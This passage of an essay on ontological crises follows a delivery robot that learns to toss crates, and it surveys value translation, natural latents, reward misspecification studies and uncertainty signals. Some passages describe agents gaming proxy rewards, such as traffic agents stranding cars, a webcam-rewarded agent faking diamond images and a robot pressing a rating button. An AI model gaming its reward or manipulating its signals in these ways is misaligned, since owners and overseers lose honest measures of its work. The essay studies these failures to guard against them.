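To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, the agent could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its present state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating that result back. The best maps make such predictions as accurate as possible, so they minimize

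$$\sum_{x} D\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\right) + D\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\right) + \sum_{x} D\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\right) + D\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\right),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. (The published formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

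The formula uses only the structure of the two models, so the names of the states don't affect the score. If the models differ only in those names, a perfect translation has a score of zero.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It at first believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five.

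A simple search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several solutions, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. The table shows this best map and the values it gives. For comparison, the last column adds a second goal, in which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value for de Blanc's goal | Value for the second goal |
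|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The second goal also translates sensibly, with the new middle place worth the average of its neighbours.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, though the middle place has only a 28% chance of coming back as itself. The simulation is also rough there. A step right from the middle place always leads to place 4, but the old model, translated both ways, gives this only a 36% chance and gives the end of the corridor 50%. The values are still translated correctly, largely because the agent has a distinct sensor reading for the end it cares about.

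De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. More importantly here, he treats the sets of actions and sensor readings as fixed properties of the agent's body. The formula compares the two models one action at a time, so every action needs a matrix in both models. De Blanc leaves it to others to work out what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced, and a robot that learns to toss raises the same difficulty.

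### Broken glass as a delivery

The method can still be tried on the crates. The robot's old model has two states, "waiting" and "delivered", and a push leads from the first to the second. Its new model has four: an empty crate waiting, a crate of glass waiting, a crate delivered intact and a crate delivered broken. Suppose the robot's only sensor detects whether a crate is at its destination.

The old model has no matrix for tossing, so the simplest extension compares the models only for pushing. The best map then sends both kinds of waiting crate to "waiting" and both kinds of delivered crate to "delivered", so broken glass gets the full value of a delivery. Adding a guess about tossing to the old model doesn't help, because the natural guess, that a tossed crate ends up delivered, leads to the same map.

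The designer can't tell from the result that the agent's values no longer apply. In the corridor, the doubtful place had two possible translations with probabilities near one half, but here every new state has a single translation with a probability of one. The models fit imperfectly because one old state has to represent both intact and broken deliveries, but a harmless distinction, such as which way up a crate lands, would cause the same kind of misfit.

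With these values, the robot expects 12 from every toss, so it tosses every crate. If the owner would value a broken crate at −20, the loss is the same as with the merged model described earlier. With the merged model, the robot could have avoided the loss by learning to tell the crates apart, but this robot can already predict every breakage and still tosses the glass.

A better sensor changes the result, though not reliably. If the robot could always hear shards rattling but its old model ruled out that reading, every possible map has an infinite score, because the reading has positive probability under the new model and zero probability under the old one. The method then fails, so the designer can at least see that something is wrong. If the old model allowed for occasional sensor errors, the map could instead send broken glass to whichever old state produced that reading more often by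 mistake.

### Three outcomes of a capability gain

When a revised model splits an old state in two, the owner's earlier instructions may bear on the split in three ways.

The revised model may split one outcome into two whose difference doesn't matter. If the owner said that only a crate's contents matter, a tossed crate has the same value whether it lands with its label up or down.

**The old values determine the new ones.** Suppose the owner defined a delivery's value as its effect on profit, and the robot knows that a broken crate reduces profit by 20. The instructions then imply that broken glass is worth −20, even though they don't mention breakages.

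The agent's old values may not determine how to value outcomes in the revised model. "A delivered crate is worth 10" can mean a crate that reaches its destination or a crate that reaches it intact. Both readings assign the same value to every delivery the robot made by pushing, but they assign different values to a crate that arrives with broken glass.

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem, describes a similar range in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He says there is sometimes a clear way to extend a concept, sometimes there are several ways, and sometimes the case is mixed. He also places complete changes of ontology and small changes of surroundings on one continuum.

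An open question about values doesn't always affect the decision. With an empty crate, tossing scores higher than pushing on both readings, by 12 to 10. With a crate of glass, a toss scores 12 on one reading and −20 on the other. An agent that acted only where the readings agreed would toss the empty crates and have no settled preference about the rest. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for building them into AI systems, and it raises the problem of an agent whose definition of the world's state changes as it revises its model.

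Reverse Bayesianism doesn't close the gap either, because it preserves the utilities of known consequences and gives none for a new one.

### Whether the gap was always there

In the robot's case, tossing doesn't seem to have created this problem. The owner's instruction was already ambiguous, and the robot's two possible value functions already disagreed about broken glass. That disagreement had no consequences until tossing made broken glass possible.

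It is less clearly right about the owner. The owner would have said no if asked at any time whether shards count as a delivery. The gap was therefore in the instructions, and asking the owner one question would have filled it. In other cases, people have no answer ready. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that finds an unforeseen way to give value to its shareholders, involving teddy bears grown from human brain tissue. He writes that he could end up supporting or opposing what it does, depending on the circumstances.

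*Ontology identification*, an essay on AI alignment, gives a simpler example. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns that atoms have parts, and that carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The essay compares the question of whether carbon-14 diamond counts with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental parts of a person but not others. Even if the facts are completely clear in both cases, redefining "carbon" or "person" in terms of smaller parts decides a question of value, perhaps without anyone noticing.

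If people had no view about carbon-14 before, their values probably didn't already contain an answer. They may be making a new decision, and a translation presented as only preserving their values would settle the question for them.

### Values over sensor readings

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining values over what the agent senses, since a change of model doesn't change the sensors. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which always tries to maximize the numbers arriving in its reward channel. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a more recent account of how agents revise causal models, makes utility a special variable in the model. It describes as reasonable, though not necessary, the assumption that the agent can always observe that variable. Under this assumption, the agent always knows how well it has done, even when it is wrong about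 other things.

For the robot, the approach works if the sensor responds to what the owner cares about. Customer ratings would fall after the first broken delivery, without any translation, but a sensor that only detects a crate's location would still report success.

De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that values pictures of diamonds from its webcam and could arrange for the webcam to show them without making any diamonds. New actions strengthen this objection. A robot that can only push may be unable to interfere with the rating system, but one that gains an arm might be able to press the customer's button.

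### Keeping the original ontology

Another approach lets the agent build any model it likes but requires it to assign value only in its original terms, so it never loses its values. But the original term for the crates is "delivered", so this rule also gives broken glass full value. A stricter version lets the agent redefine its values once the new definition agrees with the old one in every case the old one covered, but both readings of "delivered" pass that test.

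*Ontology identification* describes a stranger failure, in which the designers also restrict the agent's beliefs to the original ontology. The diamond-making agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in the real one.

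This example assumes an agent with unlimited computing power and a badly chosen set of hypotheses. An ordinary agent could keep "delivered" as a rough category alongside a more detailed model, just as an engineer can think about an aircraft's wings while knowing that they are made of atoms. According to the essay, such multi-level models are more realistic, but nobody had yet proposed a formal theory of how to reason with them. The essay also predicts that agents will face the problem long before they discover new physics, because they may find more efficient ways to represent the things they already value.

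### Labelled examples

If the agent keeps examples of good and bad outcomes instead of a definition of its goal, it can relearn the goal in terms of the new model. This works well when the concept is clear and only its representation has changed. For example, a robot with 1,000 photographs of successful deliveries can relearn "delivered" after its internal states are completely redesigned.

All 1,000 photographs come from pushing, so they show only intact crates and fit both readings equally well. More photographs of pushing would not help to tell the readings apart. A single photograph of a broken crate, labelled as a failure, would rule out the reading that ignores breakage, but someone has to supply it, and the robot needs a reason to ask for it.

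Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the term "model splintering" for cases in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. They argue that AI alignment requires the ability to safely extend a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general context. To do this in the crates example, the agent would have to recognise that the photographs support two readings.

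An agent could ask people which reading to choose, but *Ontology identification* points out that it would also need a definition of the people to ask, and that this definition can fail in the same way. For example, an agent that looks for programmers made of classical atoms may conclude that there are none.

### Concepts that stay the same across models

Some concepts may be safer than others for stating a goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent's concept must also be expressible in another agent's model, even if the models' internal structures differ. Their answer also applies to one agent's old and new models.

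A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose the old and new models make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable in the old model and $\Lambda'$ one in the new model. Each must account for everything the two observations have in common, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

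They prove that $\Lambda$ is guaranteed to be a function of $\Lambda'$, whatever the new model looks like, exactly when $\Lambda$ is also redundant, meaning that either observation alone determines it, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is a good approximate example, because it can be worked out from any sizeable portion of a gas at equilibrium, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common.

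A short proof uses information theory, as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also does. Writing $H$ for the remaining uncertainty and $I$ for shared information,

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') = I\left(f_1(X_1);\, f_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda'\right) \le I\left(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda'\right) = 0.$$

Knowing $\Lambda'$ leaves no uncertainty about $\Lambda$. The converse holds because the new model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable. If a concept still applies under both choices, it must be computable from either observation alone.

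The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of a batch records whether heads or tails came up more often, and it is almost always the same for both batches. Their theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

For the pushing robot, let $X_1$ be the location sensor and $X_2$ the customer's signature. Every crate that arrives gets a signature, so "delivered" is a natural latent. The new model's variable has the values "not delivered", "intact" and "broken", and by the theorem, "delivered" is a function of it. But the guarantee covers only events that are possible under the two models' shared predictions. Those predictions concern pushing, which never breaks anything, so the function may classify "broken" as either delivered or not delivered.

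After the robot starts tossing crates, the theorem may no longer apply. If customers refuse to sign for broken glass, a crate can be in the right place without a signature, and neither its location nor the signature alone is enough to determine whether it counts as delivered. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation determines and that explains all of the connection between them. The theorem is therefore most useful to designers for judging which concepts are likely to survive a better description of the same events, and less useful for events that a new action makes possible.

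### State spaces as part of valuing

The replies so far treat an agent's values and its description of the world as separate, so that either can change without the other. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that this separation is incomplete in people. She uses "state space" for the way an agent divides the world and its options into coarse categories for planning.

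Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it's important to keep meat and dairy apart. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because some of her old values survive in the questions she asks.

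Alternatively, a state space may merely reflect values held elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If a designer fixes a robot's rewards and then chooses the most useful state space for earning them, the rewards explain the state space completely. But people's categories also come from language, culture, habit and earlier values. She argues that these influences are systematic enough to carry information about what people value that their explicit values don't contain. The evidence is mainly psychological research on how people divide experience into events. Aronowitz knows of no experiment that tests whether past values persist in present state spaces, as they do in Masha's case. Her argument covers only agents with limited computing power.

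If Aronowitz is right, an agent like Masha can't simply transfer its values to a new state space, because changing the state space changes part of the values. The influence can also run the other way. In another of her examples, Zaid picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by their effect on birds, and this gives him some reason to start caring about birds. Aronowitz isn't sure readers will find this intuitive.

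The delivery robot's case is closer to that of the designed agent. Its model merged the two kinds of crate because the difference didn't matter for pushing, so the merger isn't evidence that the owner didn't care about broken glass. A translation that gives both delivered states the same value wrongly relies on the merger as evidence of this.

### Finer control and lower true reward

There is experimental evidence that an agent can serve its designers' aims less well as it becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on a proxy reward and measured a different, "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. The study used nine proxies in four simulations: traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid.

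| Capability increased | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the agent's network | All four | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four |
| Length of training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Amount of testing for infection | COVID | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

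In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks let cars join a motorway from a side road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled from joining at all. Most cars were already on the motorway, so the average speed rose, but the stopped cars waited indefinitely and the average commute became much longer.

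The test of action precision is the closest to a capability gain. Pan and colleagues rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step and varied the step's size. A smaller step gives the agent more actions. Agents with finer control earned about as much proxy reward but less true reward. This resembles the robot's case, since a measure that was adequate for coarse actions became a worse guide when the agent had more options. But the abrupt drops in true reward came from larger networks, and Pan and colleagues tested precision in only one of the simulations. They also compared agents at different levels of precision rather than following one agent through an upgrade.

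The proxies weren't obviously bad, since in most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the difference. More capability also wasn't always harmful. In Riverraid, rewarding the agent for surviving without shooting worked well because larger networks survived longer and so scored more points.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing an agent's choices with a trusted agent's. Each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task.

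### Wrong rewards and undefined values

These experiments don't involve an ontological crisis, because both rewards were defined for every possible outcome and the agents' descriptions of the world didn't change. Pan and colleagues use the phrase "ontological misspecification", but they mean that the proxy and the true reward measure the same concept in different ways, such as congestion by speed or by commuting time.

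*Epistemic Traps* (2026) also traces harmful behaviour to errors in the world model. It analyses an agent that may be unable to represent the true model. The agent learns the best model it can represent and acts rationally on it, using a fixed utility function $u(a, y)$ over actions $a$ and consequences $y$. If the agent gains an action, somebody has to extend $u$ to cover it, even if all the consequences are familiar.

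The three problems need different remedies, as the crates show.

| Problem | What the robot does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Expects a tossed crate of glass to arrive intact | Data on what happens to tossed crates |
| Wrong reward | Predicts the breakage and follows a rule that scores it as a success | A corrected rule |
| Ontological crisis | Predicts the breakage and has no settled value for it | A decision about what broken glass is worth |

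An agent can move from the last problem to the second without any sign. Before the translation, the robot's values did not determine how to value broken glass, so it had a reason to ask the owner. Once the map classifies broken glass as delivered, the robot's utility function is complete and it no longer has a reason to ask.

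## Detecting and preparing for actions the model does not cover

Someone has to notice that the model doesn't cover tossing before anyone will ask the owner about broken glass. An engineer who adds a toss command can easily search the robot's records, find no tosses, and conclude that any prediction about tossing is a guess. It is much harder to tell whether the model's description of states includes the distinctions that tossing depends on.

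Ordinary checks for unfamiliar inputs help little with either problem. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) notes that they mostly look for changes in static inputs and ignore how the future depends on the agent's actions. The warehouse looks the same after the delivery robot learns to toss, so these checks are unlikely to flag the change.

### Disagreement among several models

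The most common signal of uncertainty comes from training several models on the same data, each starting from different random parameters. They should make similar predictions where the data settle the answer, and may differ elsewhere. For $M$ models with predictions $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and average prediction $\mu$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement as

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(s,a) - \mu(s,a) \rVert^2 .$$

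Disagreement among models predicts their errors best near the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) measured the rank correlation between the disagreement among five models and their actual errors in a simulated running task. It was 0.68 in situations typical of a trained policy, but only 0.03 in random ones. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for these models, but the same formula made it slightly worse for two other kinds of model.

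Disagreement among predictors can even fall while their errors grow. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained five predictors on the internal states of a model like Dreamer's and studied imagined sequences of 50 steps. Sequences that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to familiar ones, where the predictors agreed, even when the real simulation had reached different states. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also overestimated its return. Such a model might predict that a tossed crate becomes an ordinary delivered crate after a step or two. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative.

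### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, argue that uncertainty should depend on how much experience supports a prediction, which the prediction itself may not reveal. Their model estimates an amount of evidence $S$ for each combination of state and action, and defines its doubt as

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S},$$

where $W$ is a constant, 2 in their example. Doubt is 1 with no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Training lowers $S$ wherever the data do not support it.

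In one test, Wen and colleagues opened a door that had been closed during training, revealing a new room. They scored each signal by how well it separated views of the new room from familiar views, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With Dreamer as the underlying model, their measure scored 0.77, while disagreement among separately trained copies scored 0.21. The copies disagreed less in the new room than elsewhere because its walls were familiar.

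Another test replaced the actions in imagined sequences with random ones. With Dreamer, doubt rose by between 30% and 133%, while none of the eleven alternative measures rose by more than 14%. Some of those alternatives responded strongly with a different underlying model, so their weak response isn't universal. The random actions came from the agent's existing set, so the test doesn't establish how doubt would respond to a new action.

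### Why the models agree about the crates

Both signals can miss the merged crates. If several models treat tossing as similar to pushing, they may all predict about 10 for a toss before the robot has tried one.

Trying the action doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 95% of crates are empty, and five copies of the merged model each learn from a random resampling of 1,000 tosses. The rewards have a standard deviation of about 7, so each copy's prediction typically differs from 10.4 by about 0.22. The predictions are nearly the same, but all are wrong by about 1.6 for every empty crate and 30.4 for every crate of glass. More tosses would bring the predictions closer together without making them right about any crate. If the evidence $S$ simply counted tosses, doubt would be down to 0.2% after these 1,000.

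Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. The merged models treat breakages as random, although a robot that recorded the contents could predict every breakage.

*Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) reports a similar failure in engineering, where several models with the same architecture agreed on a droplet size that was too small. For the robot, a designer could add a model that predicts the result of a toss directly from camera images. Once that model had learned to recognise glass, it would clearly disagree with the merged models, predicting −20 where they predicted 10.4.

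### Inconsistency between a model and its values

An agent with only one model can compare the model with its value function. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate the value of a state several times, using a different number of Bellman updates in the model each time. If $v$ is the learned value function and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the model's update for policy $\pi$, the estimates are

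$$v(s),\; \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v(s),\; \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^2 v(s),\; \dots,\; \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^n v(s).$$

The signal is the standard deviation of the value estimates. It is zero if the model and values are both correct, because updating the true values with a correct model leaves them unchanged. A large standard deviation means that the model, the values, or both are wrong.

In a small grid world, the signal was higher in a corner that Filos and colleagues had left out of the training data. In five video games, it was higher on unseen levels than on training levels, and it fell as they trained on more levels. They also used it to guide exploration in a simulated walking task from which they had removed small rewards. With the highest of three thresholds for removing rewards, the average score rose from 80 to 330 out of a possible 1,000. With the middle threshold, it rose from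 570 to 1,000. Each result comes from three runs.

These tests covered unfamiliar states, new levels and changed dynamics, but not added actions. If $\pi$ is the robot's old policy, the estimates never involve a toss. In the long shift with $\gamma = 0.9$, the merged model gives a value of 100 for every number of pushes, so the inconsistency is zero.

Filos and colleagues also allow updates that choose the best action. If the merged model predicts 10.4 for a toss and the value function still gives 100, one update gives 100.4 and two give 100.76. The small differences between these estimates show that the value function is out of date. Once the robot has learned the new value of 104, the estimates match again, and the robot still tosses the glass.

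Some training methods deliberately weaken the signal. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) train a model and value function to agree on imagined sequences, and one version of this method speeds up learning. They warn that agreement alone is not enough, since a model that predicts zero reward everywhere agrees perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere. If the imagined sequences included tosses before the robot had tried any, this training could remove the disagreement that serves as a warning without adding any information about tossing.

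### Prediction errors after acting

After the robot acts, it can compare the result with its prediction. A large error is useful evidence that the model does not cover the action, but a small error may not be evidence that it does. In Wen and colleagues' test, Dreamer's one-step prediction error was usually lower in the newly opened room than in familiar ones, so it scored only 0.10 as a way to detect the new room.

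Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, explain another way this can happen. If a faulty motor makes a robot move less than its command specifies, there is less movement to predict, and the total error may fall. They therefore measure only the part of the error that a list of possible faults could cause:

$$s_t = J_t^\top\, \Sigma_t^{-1}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the prediction error, $J_t$ describes how each fault would change the prediction, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the model's ordinary errors. When the total over several steps is large enough, the robot estimates the fault and adjusts its commands to compensate, without retraining the model.

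This correction raised success in a simulated pushing task from 65% to 86%. On a real arm with an offset in its base joint, it cut the average error in reaching a target from 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5. It could help a delivery robot that veers to one side after an engineer fits a heavy arm. It doesn't help with tossing, because it assumes that the fault rotates, stretches or skews familiar movements.

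The merged model's errors average zero as long as the mix of crates stays the same, so the robot can find the problem only by checking whether the errors vary with something it has observed but left out of the model.

### Ranges that depend on the policy

A designer can also attach a range to each prediction, wide enough to include 90% of past results. Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this with recordings of a robot arm in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*. When they chose the width from data with mostly small movements and tested it on data with mostly large ones, the ranges included only 55% of results, although neither the model nor the arm had changed.

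They restored coverage to about 91% by giving each recorded result a weight. If both policies face the same mix of states, the weight is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

If the old policy never took an action, the denominator is zero and there are no results to reweight. The method therefore needs some trials of a new action.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With 95% of crates empty, a range from 8.8 to 12 includes 95% of toss rewards but misses the reward for every crate of glass. If the share of glass then rises to half, coverage falls to 50%. Reweighting can't correct this when the model merges empty crates with crates of glass, because the weights depend only on what the model records.

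### Planning that penalises uncertainty

A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to find the places where its model is too optimistic. Pessimistic planning counters this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is any measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. MOPO (2020) works this way, while MOReL (2020) cuts off imagined sequences where models disagree too much. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) uses a milder version that trains less often on uncertain imagined data. Vakalis reports that Lu and others found in 2022 that disagreement penalties tracked true model errors inconsistently.

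Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the penalty is the typical difference between resampled models, which is about $7/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tosses. A toss has a predicted advantage of 0.4 over a push, so the robot will choose to toss only after about 300 tosses. If it tosses only when its planner selects a toss, it will never collect that many. After 1,000 tosses made for some other reason, the penalty is only 0.22, and the robot tosses every crate. Pessimism therefore blocks the new action while the robot has little data on it, but doesn't protect the glass once it has more data.

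Exploration methods use the same signal to seek out uncertainty. Plan2Explore, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, rewards an agent for visiting states where its models' predictions disagree. A designer could let the robot seek uncertainty in a test area and avoid it during deliveries. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes other responses to low confidence, including planning fewer steps ahead, requesting data, switching to a fallback policy and stopping safely.

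Wen and colleagues tested a simple veto in a maze. When uncertainty stayed high for three frames, the agent turned around. In one comparison, it left a repainted dead end early and reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without the veto. However, the repainting had changed only how the walls looked, so if the goal had been inside that area, the veto could have turned the agent away from it.

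Their planning score also multiplies later rewards by the accumulated trust in the steps leading to them. This is cautious only when those rewards are positive. If trust has fallen to 0.1, a later loss of 20 counts as a loss of only 2.

### Raw observations and small trials

Keeping camera images, so the robot can later look for distinctions its model lacks, mainly requires storage and processing time. An uncompressed 96 by 96 colour image takes about 28 kilobytes, so one image for each of 1,000 crates a day comes to about 10 gigabytes a year. The benefit depends on the sensor, since images of closed crates may contain no sign of glass.

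The robot can't learn what tossing does from old images, because it only pushed the crates in them. But once it has learned from a few tosses that a glint means glass, it can search the old images to estimate how often glass arrives and from which conveyor belt. This fills in part of its new model without breaking anything.

Raw images can also reduce the number of trials and broken crates. If 5% of crates hold glass and the robot picks crates at random, it needs 59 tosses for a 95% chance of including at least one crate of glass, and will break about three on average. If it first sorts its images into ten groups by appearance, and one group contains all the glass and no empty crates, tossing one crate from each group reveals the problem and breaks only one crate. However, the sorting could follow the labels instead and miss the glass. Where even one failure would do too much damage, the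 robot should try the action on dummy crates or in a simulator, though these may not behave exactly like the real crates.

Trials should test the predicted effects of actions as well as rewards. Across five sizes of a released TD-MPC2 model, Vakalis found that reward errors stayed small while errors in the predicted effects of actions grew and returns fell. The result comes from one task and related models, so it shows only that reward accuracy can be misleading. Vakalis also changed an action from the same starting point and compared the real and predicted effects. Three models of the running task represented the runner's current speed adequately, but their predictions of how actions would change it were worse than predicting no effect.

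### Training with imagined actions

An agent can also practise during training with actions it doesn't normally have. The forum proposal *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, from a 2022 research programme, suggests occasionally giving an agent extra powers. In a grid world where the agent should collect a coin, it might be able to teleport, walk through walls, move the coin or rewrite any cell. The agent would also have an incentive to create outcomes whose reward is uncertain.

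The proposal addresses the agent's goals. An agent that has only collected yellow coins may have learned to pursue either coins or yellow things. If it can create objects, it can make a yellow line and receive no reward, then make a red coin and receive one. The post describes a planned experiment but reports no results.

Commenters raised several objections. Designers have to simulate the powers anyway, so they could train the agent in randomly altered environments instead. An agent that can teleport to the coin may never learn to walk there, so the powers should be available only some of the time. The agent might also learn to behave well only when it has the powers. It is also unclear which part of a learned model such as MuZero's corresponds to "move the coin". One suggestion is to change the model's internal state in random directions, but this requires a utility function that already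 scores the resulting states correctly.

Training with imagined actions could also improve predictions. If a simulator lets the pushing robot drop crates and penalises breakages, a crate's contents affect values during training, so a value-equivalent model can no longer merge the two kinds of crate. The simulator's designer must already know that dropped glass breaks. The robot can't learn this by practising in its own merged model, because nothing breaks there.

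### Measures that address value

Uncertainty signals and pessimistic planning address prediction. Even model-value inconsistency concerns expected reward, and it cannot detect that the reward itself is wrong.

Imagined actions and small trials can help an agent learn what outcomes are worth, but only if someone judges the results. When a simulated drop or a real toss breaks glass, the owner can say how much that matters. If the only check is a location sensor, the trial appears to succeed despite the broken glass.

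A designer could also train several reward models and have the robot ask the owner when they disagree. This method has the same weakness as disagreement about predictions. If all the models learn from photographs of intact deliveries, they may all score a crate of shards as a success, in which case the robot would not ask.
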